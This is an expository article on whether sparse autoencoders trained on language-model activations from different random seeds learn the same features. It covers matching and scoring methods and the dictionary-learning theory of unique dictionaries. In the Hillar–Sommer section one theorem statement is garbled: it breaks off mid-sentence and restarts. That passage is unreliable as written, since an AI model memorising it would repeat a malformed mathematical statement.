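# Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice? Consistency across seeds and models as a test of identifiability

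## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and identifiability

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Training starts from random numbers, and a second SAE trained on the same model and text from different random numbers may find different parts. How closely the two SAEs agree is evidence about whether the parts are variables the language model uses or one of several convenient ways to divide up its activity.

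### From activations to a dictionary

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-160M, a small open model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries. These entries are rarely interpretable one at a time. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the text, and in some parts of a language model nothing in the architecture gives individual entries a special role.

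Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied an explanation for this, called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network in superposition represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present, but this interference stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once.

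On this picture an activation vector is a sum: each feature that is present contributes its direction, multiplied by how strongly it is present. An SAE tries to work backwards from a great many such sums to the list of directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a code $z$, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

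$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i d_i .$$

Here $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The code has $n$ entries, far more than $x$ has. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one hidden unit, called a latent. The latent uses a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ to detect a pattern in $x$ and a column $d_i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to add it to the reconstruction. These columns form the dictionary. An SAE for Pythia-160M might have 4,096 latents for the model's 768 dimensions, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

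A latent is a component of one particular SAE, and a feature is the direction or concept that the latent is taken to represent, though the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably. Two SAEs can therefore share a feature, but each has its own latent for it.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. Reducing this loss alone would be useless, because a network with more latents than dimensions can copy its input. A sparse autoencoder must therefore also keep its code sparse, and the two main designs do this differently.

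- A ReLU SAE adds a penalty to the loss, $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, the sum of the latent activations times a constant that the researcher has to tune. The penalty pushes weak activations to zero. It also shrinks the activations that ought to stay, a bias that Gao and colleagues count against it.
- A TopK SAE has no penalty. Its encoder is $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

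Suppose four latents have the values 5, 3, 0.4 and −1 before this last step. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the 5 and the 3, and would keep two latents whatever the values were. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstruct better than ReLU SAEs at the same level of sparsity, and TopK has since become the most popular design.

### What a seed changes

A random number generator sets an SAE's initial weights, and the seed determines which numbers it generates. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the seed's effect. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every SAE. Only the initial weights differed, so any difference between the trained SAEs comes from those weights.

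Other experiments are less strict. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the seeds for both initialization and training, and drew batches at random from a buffer of activations. A disagreement between two of their SAEs may therefore be partly due to the order of the data.

The starting point still matters after billions of training tokens. In the usual recipe, the encoder and decoder start as transposes of each other, so each latent begins with one random direction that it both detects and writes. Training then adjusts each latent to reduce the remaining error. That error depends on what the other latents already cover, so where one latent ends up depends on where the others began.

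The SAE loss is not convex. If it were, it would be shaped like a single bowl over the space of possible weights, and training would reach the same lowest point from any starting weights. Swapping two latents shows why it isn't. If latent 1 of a trained SAE responds to French text and latent 2 to dates, a copy with the two swapped has the same loss. Convexity would require the SAE halfway between them, with every weight averaged, to do at least as well. But in that SAE, latents 1 and 2 are identical blends of French and dates, so reconstruction is worse. The original and the copy therefore lie in separate, equally deep valleys of the loss.

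Those two valleys differ only in the order of the latents, which doesn't matter. But a landscape with ridges can also have valleys whose dictionaries differ in more than order. Gradient descent follows the slope downhill, so it settles in whichever valley lies below its starting point (a local optimum), even if a deeper one exists elsewhere. Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence they observed to this. They also conjecture, plausibly, that TopK may increase the dependence because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the weights can move a latent from $k$-th place to the place below, and its activation then jumps to zero, whereas a ReLU activation falls to zero smoothly.

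Two seeds could produce different dictionaries because training gets stuck in local optima, or because two different dictionaries are tied for the best value of the training objective. We can't tell which has happened from the disagreement alone. Better optimization could fix the first problem but not the second, since even a perfect training method could return either dictionary.

### Why order and scale do not count

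Before we can say that two SAEs disagree, we have to set aside meaningless differences between them. The simplest is the order of their latents. Paulo and Belrose consider permuting the rows of a trained SAE's encoder matrix and rearranging the columns of its decoder matrix to match. ReLU acts on each value separately and TopK selects values only by size, so the code contains the same activations in a different order. The reconstruction is $b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the output is the same for every input.

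An SAE with $n$ latents thus has $n!$ versions that compute the same function but have their weights in a different order, so comparing latent 17 of one SAE with latent 17 of another is pointless. One first has to work out which latents correspond.

In a ReLU network, a latent can be rescaled without changing the function. If we multiply its encoder row and offset by a positive number $s$ and divide its decoder vector $d_i$ by $s$, its activation becomes $s z_i$, and the product of activation and decoder vector is still $z_i d_i$. The penalized loss does change, because the L1 term grows with the activations but doesn't depend on the length of the decoder vectors. Without a further constraint, training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, without making the code any sparser.

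The standard recipe closes this loophole by fixing every decoder vector at length one. TopK SAEs often do the same, although they have no penalty that rescaling could reduce. For example, *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, resets the decoder vectors to unit length after each batch. With TopK, rescaling a single latent is not strictly harmless, since it can change which latents are among the $k$ largest. Fixing the lengths rules out rescaling, so decoder vectors can differ only in direction.

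Sign ambiguity is a smaller problem because it arises only in SAEs that permit negative activations, where flipping the signs of both a decoder vector and its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In practice, ReLU and TopK SAEs allow only positive activations.

### Two senses of identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable when enough data would determine its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense because of the symmetries just described, so researchers ask whether the data determine the learned representation up to such symmetries. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that this question has long covered.

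Statistical identifiability is the property that independent trainings on the same distribution reach the same solution, up to harmless symmetries. For SAEs, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello make this precise as follows. Let two SAEs trained independently on the same distribution have encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$. The model is nearly identifiable if, in the limit of infinite data, some reordering $\Pi$ (with sign flips allowed) gives

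$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert \le \epsilon_z \ \text{ for almost every } x, \qquad \lVert D - D'\,\Pi^{\mathsf T} \rVert \le \epsilon_D ,$$

where $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$ are error tolerances. In words, the same reordering has to line up both the dictionaries and the codes. Consistency, the degree to which independently trained SAEs learn the same dictionary, covers only the second half, and the first half does not follow from it: two SAEs can hold the same dictionary and still choose different entries from it to describe the same input.

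Structural identifiability means that the solution reached is the true set of variables behind the data, $u$. The definition compares a trained representation $f$ with $u$ rather than with another trained representation, and requires $\lVert h \circ f - u \rVert \le \epsilon$ for some harmless transformation $h$. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues explain that agreement between trained representations makes them consistent, while structural identifiability makes them consistently "correct".

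The second property implies the first. If two SAEs both lie within $\epsilon$ of the truth after reordering, then they lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other, by the triangle inequality. The converse is false. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which data vary most, and it returns the same directions every time on the same data (barring ties, and up to sign). But it returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, all perpendicular, so if a network stores its features in superposition, the method will give the same wrong answer on every run.

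So disagreement between seeds is evidence against an SAE having found the true features, but agreement cannot establish that it has. However, two dictionaries may differ because each contains a different subset of the true features. In that case, every feature in both could be genuine, but neither dictionary would be complete.

Testing directly whether an SAE has found the true features requires knowing what they are, and nobody knows this for a trained language model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, that the features of a trained network are usually unknown and that researchers estimate them with tools such as SAEs. Using those estimates to check SAEs would be circular.

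Researchers can check features indirectly by testing how well a verbal description of a feature predicts when it is active, or whether editing along its direction changes the model's output. But these tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests. Low reconstruction error is even weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, without revealing any structure.

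Statistical identifiability is a much weaker requirement, and it can be tested by training the SAE twice and comparing the results. The test requires no assumptions about the true features and works on real models. Structural identifiability can be tested only on synthetic data, where the researcher knows the true features because they built them in.

### A unique list, or one useful decomposition

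Interest in seeds stems from the hope that SAEs could provide a way to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", a phrase Paulo and Belrose quote from Elhage and colleagues. They connect this hope with the 2023 essay *Interpretability Dreams*, in which the interpretability researcher Chris Olah looks forward to checking safety properties, such as that a model will never lie. Guaranteeing that a model will never do something requires a complete list of its features, since a single missing feature could be the one that causes the behavior.

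Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to think such a list exists. They write that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of features, even though all three are directions. They tentatively define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, which makes repeatability part of the definition. Still, as Paulo and Belrose reconstruct it, crediting a critical essay by Lewis Smith, the hope presupposes that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can uncover it.

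Paulo and Belrose hold the rival view. They found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and they conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. On their account, finding features means looking for useful ways to divide that space into categories, which can be divided further. This view does not require SAEs trained with different seeds to divide the space in the same way.

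Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello do not fully take either side. They treat the SAE as a statistical estimator and do not assume in advance that its features mean anything. But they consider agreement between runs a "bare minimum" for anyone who believes in a true mechanism, because two different candidates for it cannot both be correct. They also compare the instability of SAEs with an earlier disappointment in disentangled representation learning, which tries to make networks separate the independent factors behind their data.

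Under the two views, we should expect different results from retraining an SAE with a new seed. If there is one list of features and SAEs can find it, retraining should recover the same features, except any missed because the optimizer is imperfect or the dictionary is too small. If an SAE finds one of several useful decompositions, retraining may well produce a different one, which need not be worse than the first.

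## How the features of two autoencoders are matched and scored

Retraining an SAE from a new seed produces a second dictionary with its latents in a different order. To count how many features reappear, researchers need a rule for deciding which latents in the two SAEs represent the same feature. They use several matching rules and several ways to score the matches, and the score for the same SAEs can be near 50% or below 2% depending on which they choose.

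### Pairing the latents

The usual comparison uses only the decoder vectors. After scaling each vector to length one, researchers take the dot product of every vector in the first dictionary with every vector in the second. The result is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two SAEs with three latents each might give these cosines:

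| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule, nearest-neighbour matching, matches each latent in A to the latent in B with the highest cosine similarity. A1 and A2 then both match B1, A3 matches B3, and the mean cosine similarity is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.40)/3, or about 0.72.

One-to-one matching pairs each latent in B with at most one latent in A and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds that pairing without trying all $n!$ possibilities. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a mean of (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.40)/3, or 0.70. Pairing A2 with B1 instead would raise A2's cosine by 0.05 but leave A1 paired with B2, at a cosine of 0.30.

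We can also count the latents whose match has a cosine of at least 0.7. Two of the three pass under both rules. At a threshold of 0.8, two still pass under nearest-neighbour matching, but only one passes under one-to-one matching, because that rule pairs A2 with B2, at a cosine of 0.75.

Nearest-neighbour matching also depends on which SAE we start from. Starting from B, the latents' nearest neighbours in A have similarities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40, so the mean is 0.70 and only one latent passes 0.8. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) deals with this by averaging the two directions.

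The rules measure slightly different things. Suppose A has split one of B's features into two latents, both pointing close to B's vector for that feature. Nearest-neighbour matching counts both as recovered, which is reasonable if we want to know whether a given direction appears anywhere in the other dictionary. To test whether the two dictionaries match entry for entry, it is reasonable to use one-to-one matching, which counts only one of the two latents.

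The choice between the two matching rules has mattered little on real SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) matched features by nearest neighbour and then with the Hungarian algorithm. The two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978 (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one). Paulo and Belrose found that most latents had the same cosine under both rules. Where the nearest neighbour was closer than the assigned partner, that neighbour had been assigned to another latent, as B1 is in the example.

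Computing time and memory are a better reason to care which matching method is used. The running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the number of latents. In an earlier blog post on the same project, EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported that a standard implementation needed 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory for SAEs with 131,000 latents. The table of cosines for two SAEs of this size has about 17 billion entries. Nearest-neighbour matching needs only the largest entry in each row, which makes it practical to compare dozens of SAEs.

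### Averages and shared fractions

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a score based on the one-to-one mean, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $n$ decoder vectors $d_i$ and $d'_j$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(D, D') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\sigma}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\langle d_i, d'_{\sigma(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_{\sigma(i)}\rVert},$$

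where $\sigma$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The maximum removes the effect of order, and dividing by the lengths removes the effect of scale. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs, and in their experience two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate. If the true dictionary is available, as it is for synthetic data, it can take the place of $D'$, and the score is then the ground-truth version, GT-MCC. Despite the word "correlation" in the name, both scores measure angles between vectors and do not involve the latents' activations.

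The absolute value in the formula makes the score ignore sign. This suits methods whose components have no fixed sign, but it is less suitable for ReLU and TopK SAEs, whose activations are never negative. Two latents with opposite decoder vectors change the reconstruction in opposite directions, yet PW-MCC would score them as a perfect match. Such pairs are probably rare, and Paulo and Belrose avoid the problem by keeping the sign.

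The main alternative to a mean is the shared fraction, the share of latents whose match passes a threshold, usually 0.7. Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model, and Paulo and Belrose report that 30% of features were shared on another. The first figure is a mean and the second is a shared fraction, so they are not directly comparable, though readers can easily confuse them.

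The share of matched pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7 only loosely constrains the mean cosine of the same pairs, and vice versa. If 30% of pairs reach 0.7, the mean could be as low as 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, with the other pairs at zero, or nearly as high as 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, with the other pairs just below the threshold. If the mean is 0.80, anywhere from about a third to all of the pairs could reach 0.7.

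Real cosines are less extreme. Paulo and Belrose measured cosines that fell into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. Suppose the close counterparts average 0.95 and the other pairs 0.30. A shared fraction of 30% then corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.50, and a mean cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a shared fraction of about 77%. On these assumed values, the published results still differ, with mean cosines of 0.80 and about 0.50, or shared fractions of about 77% and 30%. Part of that gap may be due to a stricter definition of "shared".

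### Requiring the encoders to agree

A latent's encoder vector, which determines when the latent is active, can diverge from its decoder vector during training. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both runs pair the same two latents and both cosine similarities are above 0.7.

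In EleutherAI's SAEs for Pythia-160M, the two matchings usually agreed when the cosines were high and disagreed when they were low. The average cosine was 0.72 for latents that got the same partner both times and 0.33 for the rest. According to its post, EleutherAI chose 0.7 as the threshold because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose two matchings disagree. So 0.7 started as a convenient cut-off for one pair of SAEs and has no special geometric meaning. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart.

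The strict rule can greatly reduce the share of latents that count as matched. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, from three seeds, using the standard recipe for starting weights and decoder lengths. The mean nearest-neighbour cosine was 0.48, and 48% of latents had a neighbour above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the strict rule. That rule adds both the one-to-one requirement and the encoder test, and these figures don't separate their effects. The encoder test is the more likely cause of the drop, because one-to-one matching usually changes the result little.

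A PW-MCC of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 30% are compatible. PW-MCC ignores the encoder, while the strict rule also compares encoder vectors, so a single pair of SAEs could have both scores if many latents had similar decoder vectors but different encoder vectors.

The result also depends on which latents are counted in the denominator. When Jedryszek and Crook repeated the MNIST experiment with a penalty on the size of the weights, 12.5% of all latents were strictly shared. The proportion was 22.5% among latents they considered alive, meaning those whose encoder and decoder vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.1. Either figure is legitimate if the paper states which one it gives.

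### Scoring one feature across many seeds

Comparing two SAEs tells us whether a feature came back once. To estimate how reliably it comes back, Gerasimov and colleagues train $N+1$ SAEs from different seeds, choose one as the anchor (numbered 0), and search for each of its features in the others. The estimated reappearance probability of feature $i$ is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_{j}\,\cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge\theta\Big\},$$

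with $\theta = 0.7$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if SAE number $k$ has at least one decoder vector that close to the anchor's and 0 otherwise, so $\hat p_i$ is simply the fraction of other runs that contain a match. They call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment $N$ was 95, so a stable feature had to turn up in at least 91 of the other SAEs and an unstable one in at most four.

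Averaging $\hat p_i$ over all features gives the average nearest-neighbour shared fraction between the anchor and the other SAEs. The individual values are more informative than this average. An average of 0.75 could mean that three quarters of the features always reappear and the others never do, or that every feature reappears three times out of four. We could keep the reliable features and discard the rest only in the first case, because in the second no feature is reliable.

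With few seeds, we can't reliably distinguish features that reappear consistently from those that reappear only some of the time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used three seeds in its main experiments and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other seeds. A feature with a one-half probability of reappearing in each seed would be called stable a quarter of the time. If it had to match in all of 95 comparisons, it would almost never be called stable.

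### What unrelated dictionaries would score

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be by chance. In a space with 512 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. But matching picks the best of many candidates, and the nearest of 8,192 random vectors typically has a cosine of about 0.17. The chance baseline for a mean score is therefore above zero, and it rises as the dictionary grows or the number of dimensions shrinks.

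The similarity expected by chance is still far below 0.7. Lim and colleagues tested this on SAEs of that size, trained on the language model Pythia-70M, by randomly rotating one of the two dictionaries. The rotation preserves every angle within the dictionary, including any crowding of its vectors, but destroys its correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. The fraction of features counted as shared at that threshold is therefore very unlikely to include many chance matches.

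Mean scores need more care, because a low one can be hard to distinguish from no agreement. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every score alongside a random dictionary's score on the same metric. In its experiments with little training compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

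### Whether matched latents mean the same thing

Two latents with similar decoder vectors add similar directions to the reconstruction, but they may not activate on the same text. When people say that two SAEs found the same feature, most mean that the latents activate on the same text.

Song and colleagues tested this with verbal explanations. They matched the latents of two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, had an automated system describe each latent in words, and asked a language model to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. The ratings rose with the cosine:

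| Cosine of the matched pair | Mean similarity of explanations | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.71 | 0.2% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.19 | 1.9% |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.27 | 6.0% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.12 | 8.7% |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 8.28 | 83.3% |

The trend is clear, though each rating is an average over just 20 sampled pairs. The top bin is also too wide to support any particular threshold, since it contains 83% of all pairs and groups those at 0.6 with those at 0.99.

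Paulo and Belrose give examples of latent pairs at different cosine similarities. At 0.97, both latents responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often", and at 0.75 both responded to percent signs. At 0.10, one responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and the other to characters inside longer words. They chose low-cosine pairs in which the first SAE's latent had a good explanation and the second's had a poor one, so these pairs show what a failed match can look like but not how much the latents in a typical failed match differ.

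Activations are more direct evidence because no language model has to interpret them. Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of each feature that had a match above 0.7 in both other seeds with those of its match over 1.3 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.90. For comparison, they correlated the same features with the second-best match in the other SAE, the nearest neighbour within the same SAE, and a random feature that was active equally often. None of these three comparisons had a median correlation above 0.03.

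The low correlation for second-best matches is especially informative because a latent in a crowded part of the dictionary could pass the threshold by landing near a neighbour of its true counterpart. If that were common, correlations should be lowest in the most crowded regions, but they were higher there (0.95) than in the least crowded ones (0.87). The check covers only features that had already passed in every seed, so it shows that decoder matches above 0.7 can usually be trusted, but not that the SAEs as wholes respond alike.

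### Whether one latent can replace its match

Researchers often use features to change a model's behavior, for instance by removing one and observing the effect. A harder test of a match is therefore whether removing either latent has the same effect. Gerasimov and colleagues mention an anonymous 2026 benchmark of cross-seed correspondence that uses similar tests, based on ablation and substitution, to evaluate matching methods. It covers cosine matching and optimal transport methods, which can divide one latent's match among several others.

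Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran an ablation test on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a vector for each of its patches. Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings and paired their latents with the Hungarian algorithm. To ablate a latent, Li subtracted its contribution (its activation times its decoder vector) from every patch, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output. Ablating the matched latent gave a second change $\delta'$. The error of the pair, summed over 500 images, is

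$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

and a pair passes if this is at most 0.25. A match that had the right effect at half the strength would just pass.

Each of the three settings had 2,560 matched pairs, of which 12%, 41% and 70% passed. As a control, Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents, and none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. So matching finds real counterparts, but many are not interchangeable.

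In Li's results, no pair passed unless its decoder and encoder cosines were both above 0.7. Among the pairs that met this condition, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the shares that passed were 59%, 79% and 89%. In a separate development setting, the cosine thresholds that best predicted a pass were 0.71 for the encoder and 0.96 for the decoder.

A short calculation explains why the decoder needs such a high cosine. Before the later layers act on it, the difference between two latents' contributions has the relative size

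$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all patches, and $r$ is the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. Suppose $c$ is 0.7 and the latents are active on the same patches in the same proportions, so $\rho = 1$. If their activations are also equal in size, $r = 1$ and the error is 0.6. The most favorable value, $r = 0.7$, lowers the error only to 0.51, about twice the permitted 0.25. Even with $\rho = 1$, the error can fall to 0.25 only if $c$ is at least 0.87. The error at the edited layer alone predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 pairs in each setting.

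Li tested whether features failed because the second SAE had split them over several latents, which one-to-one matching would miss. Building each replacement from a weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents raised the number of passes only slightly, from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best setting and from 304 to 345 in the worst. For most of the features that failed, this method found no good substitute in the second SAE.

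These were vision models, and each SAE was trained on only 4,000 images, so the percentages may not hold for language models. The calculation still applies to them because it depends only on how an SAE adds up its latents. A cosine of 0.7 is good evidence that two latents represent a similar feature, but swapping one for the other calls for a much higher cosine.

### Comparing codes as well as dictionaries

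Everything that PW-MCC measures is in the dictionary, but the definition of identifiability given earlier also requires the codes to agree. Suppose that two SAEs both have decoder vectors for French text, for legal text and for French legal text, and that the third vector is close to the sum of the other two. Given a French contract, one encoder might activate the third latent and the other might activate the first two. Their dictionaries would match perfectly, and a researcher who looked up which latents were active would get different answers. (Theory gives conditions on the dictionary that rule this out.)

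*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) draws the same distinction between recovering the code when the dictionary is known and recovering the dictionary from the data. An SAE's encoder makes recovering the code harder than necessary because it computes the code in a single pass, using the same weights for all inputs, instead of searching for the best code for each input. This shortcut, called amortized inference, leaves errors that can differ between runs.

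Nelson and colleagues write that the codes are often unstable even where the dictionaries look fairly stable. They cite Paulo and Belrose, who measured encoder and decoder weights rather than codes, so the support is indirect. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measure the consistency of dictionaries and codes separately. They match the decoder vectors with the Hungarian algorithm and report the mean cosine as dictionary consistency. For the same pairs, they correlate activations across inputs and report the average as coefficient consistency. They abbreviate this second score as MCC, but Song and colleagues use that name for the cosine between decoder vectors.

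The two scores can differ considerably. In one of Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, where the true dictionary and codes were known, a ReLU SAE scored 0.98 for its dictionary but only 0.83 for its codes. When they kept the learned dictionary and searched for the best code for each input, the code score rose to 0.975. The encoder therefore caused nearly all of the error in the codes, and no comparison of decoder vectors could have detected it.

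## When theory guarantees a unique dictionary

An SAE's dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more vectors than the activation space has dimensions. In general, neither such a dictionary nor its codes are unique. But mathematicians who study this problem, known as dictionary learning, have proved that sparsity can make the dictionary unique up to order and scale. If SAEs met the conditions of these theorems, any two seeds that fitted the data would produce the same dictionary.

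### How sparsity fixes the directions

Suppose a dictionary consists of three vectors in a plane, no two of them parallel. If each data point can be any linear combination of the three, the points fill the plane, and any other three vectors that span the plane can reconstruct them equally well. Even with the dictionary fixed, each point has infinitely many codes.

Now suppose each point uses only one of the three vectors. The points then lie on three lines through the origin. Another dictionary of three vectors that also uses one vector per point must have one vector along each line, so it can differ from the original only in order, length and sign.

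When each point uses $k$ vectors, the lines become $k$-dimensional subspaces, and we can find single directions where the subspaces cross. Take $k = 2$ in a space with many dimensions. Tokens with the features "French" and "legal" lie in one plane, and tokens with the features "French" and "date" lie in another. The two planes share only the French direction. For this to work, two planes must not share a direction unless they share a feature, and the data must contain enough different combinations of features.

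### Spark and unique codes

The spark of a dictionary is the size of the smallest set of its vectors in which one is a linear combination of the others. Song and colleagues build on a criterion Donoho and Elad published in 2003: if the spark is greater than $2k$, no vector has two different codes with at most $k$ active latents.

To prove this, suppose $z$ and $z'$ are two such codes for the same vector. Then $Dz = Dz'$, so $D(z - z') = 0$. The difference $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Any nonzero entries would give a linear dependence among at most $2k$ dictionary vectors, which is impossible when the spark is above $2k$, so $z = z'$.

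The converse also holds. If some set of $2k$ or fewer vectors is dependent, there are weights $h \neq 0$ on those vectors with $Dh = 0$. We can write $h$ as $f - f'$, where $f$ and $f'$ each have at most $k$ nonzero entries. Then $Df = Df'$, so the same vector has two codes.

The earlier example of vectors for French text, legal text and French legal text fails this test. If the third is proportional to the sum of the other two, the spark is at most 3, so codes are guaranteed to be unique only for $k = 1$.

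Any $m + 1$ vectors in $m$ dimensions are dependent, so an overcomplete dictionary can meet the spark condition only if $2k \le m$. Pythia-160M easily satisfies this inequality, with 768 dimensions and typical values of $k$ below 100. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that if we draw the entries of a suitably sized matrix at random from a continuous distribution, the matrix meets the condition with probability 1. However, training does not draw a dictionary at random, and related concepts could easily lead to vectors that are nearly sums of others. Checking whether a given matrix meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for every matrix.

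### The Hillar–Sommer theorem

The spark condition makes codes unique once we know the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that it can also make the dictionary unique. For dictionaries with $n$ vectors, their theorem guarantees that there is a set of

$$N = k\binom{n}{k}^{2}$$

For some $N$, there is a set of $N$ $k$-sparse codes with the following property. If any dictionary $A$ with spark above $2k$ generates data from these codes, and another dictionary $B$ of $n$ vectors reconstructs all the data exactly with $k$-sparse codes, then $B$ and its codes match $A$ and the original codes up to order and scale.

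Song and colleagues call the $N$ codes a witness set and state the theorem for two dictionaries that both meet the spark condition. The original theorem is a little stronger because only $A$ has to meet the condition, and it follows that $B$ does too.

The size of the witness set comes from a counting argument. The support of a code is the set of latents active in it, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ supports of size $k$. The witness set has $k\binom{n}{k}$ codes for each support, with values such that any $k$ of them are linearly independent. Since $B$ also has only $\binom{n}{k}$ supports, at least $k$ of the data points that share a support in $A$ must share one in $B$. Those $k$ points span the subspace of the support in $A$, and they lie in a subspace of $B$ with at most $k$ dimensions, so the two subspaces are identical. Every subspace of $A$ therefore reappears in $B$, and a further lemma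 recovers the individual vectors from the way these subspaces overlap.

For 16 latents and $k = 3$, there are 560 supports, and the witness set has $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ codes. The numbers grow very quickly:

| | 16 latents, $k = 3$ | 16,384 latents, $k = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Possible supports, $\binom{n}{k}$ | 560 | about $10^{181}$ |
| Witness set, $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ | 940,800 | about $10^{363}$ |
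| Later bound that allows noise, $n(k-1)\binom{n}{k} + n$ | 17,936 | about $10^{187}$ |
| Random codes, $k+1$ per support | 2,240 | about $10^{182}$ |

The last row gives another result from Hillar and Sommer. If we fix $A$ and draw the activation values at random, $k + 1$ codes per support are enough with probability one. If we also draw the supports at random, $\frac{k+1}{\beta}\binom{n}{k}$ codes are enough with probability at least $1 - \beta$.

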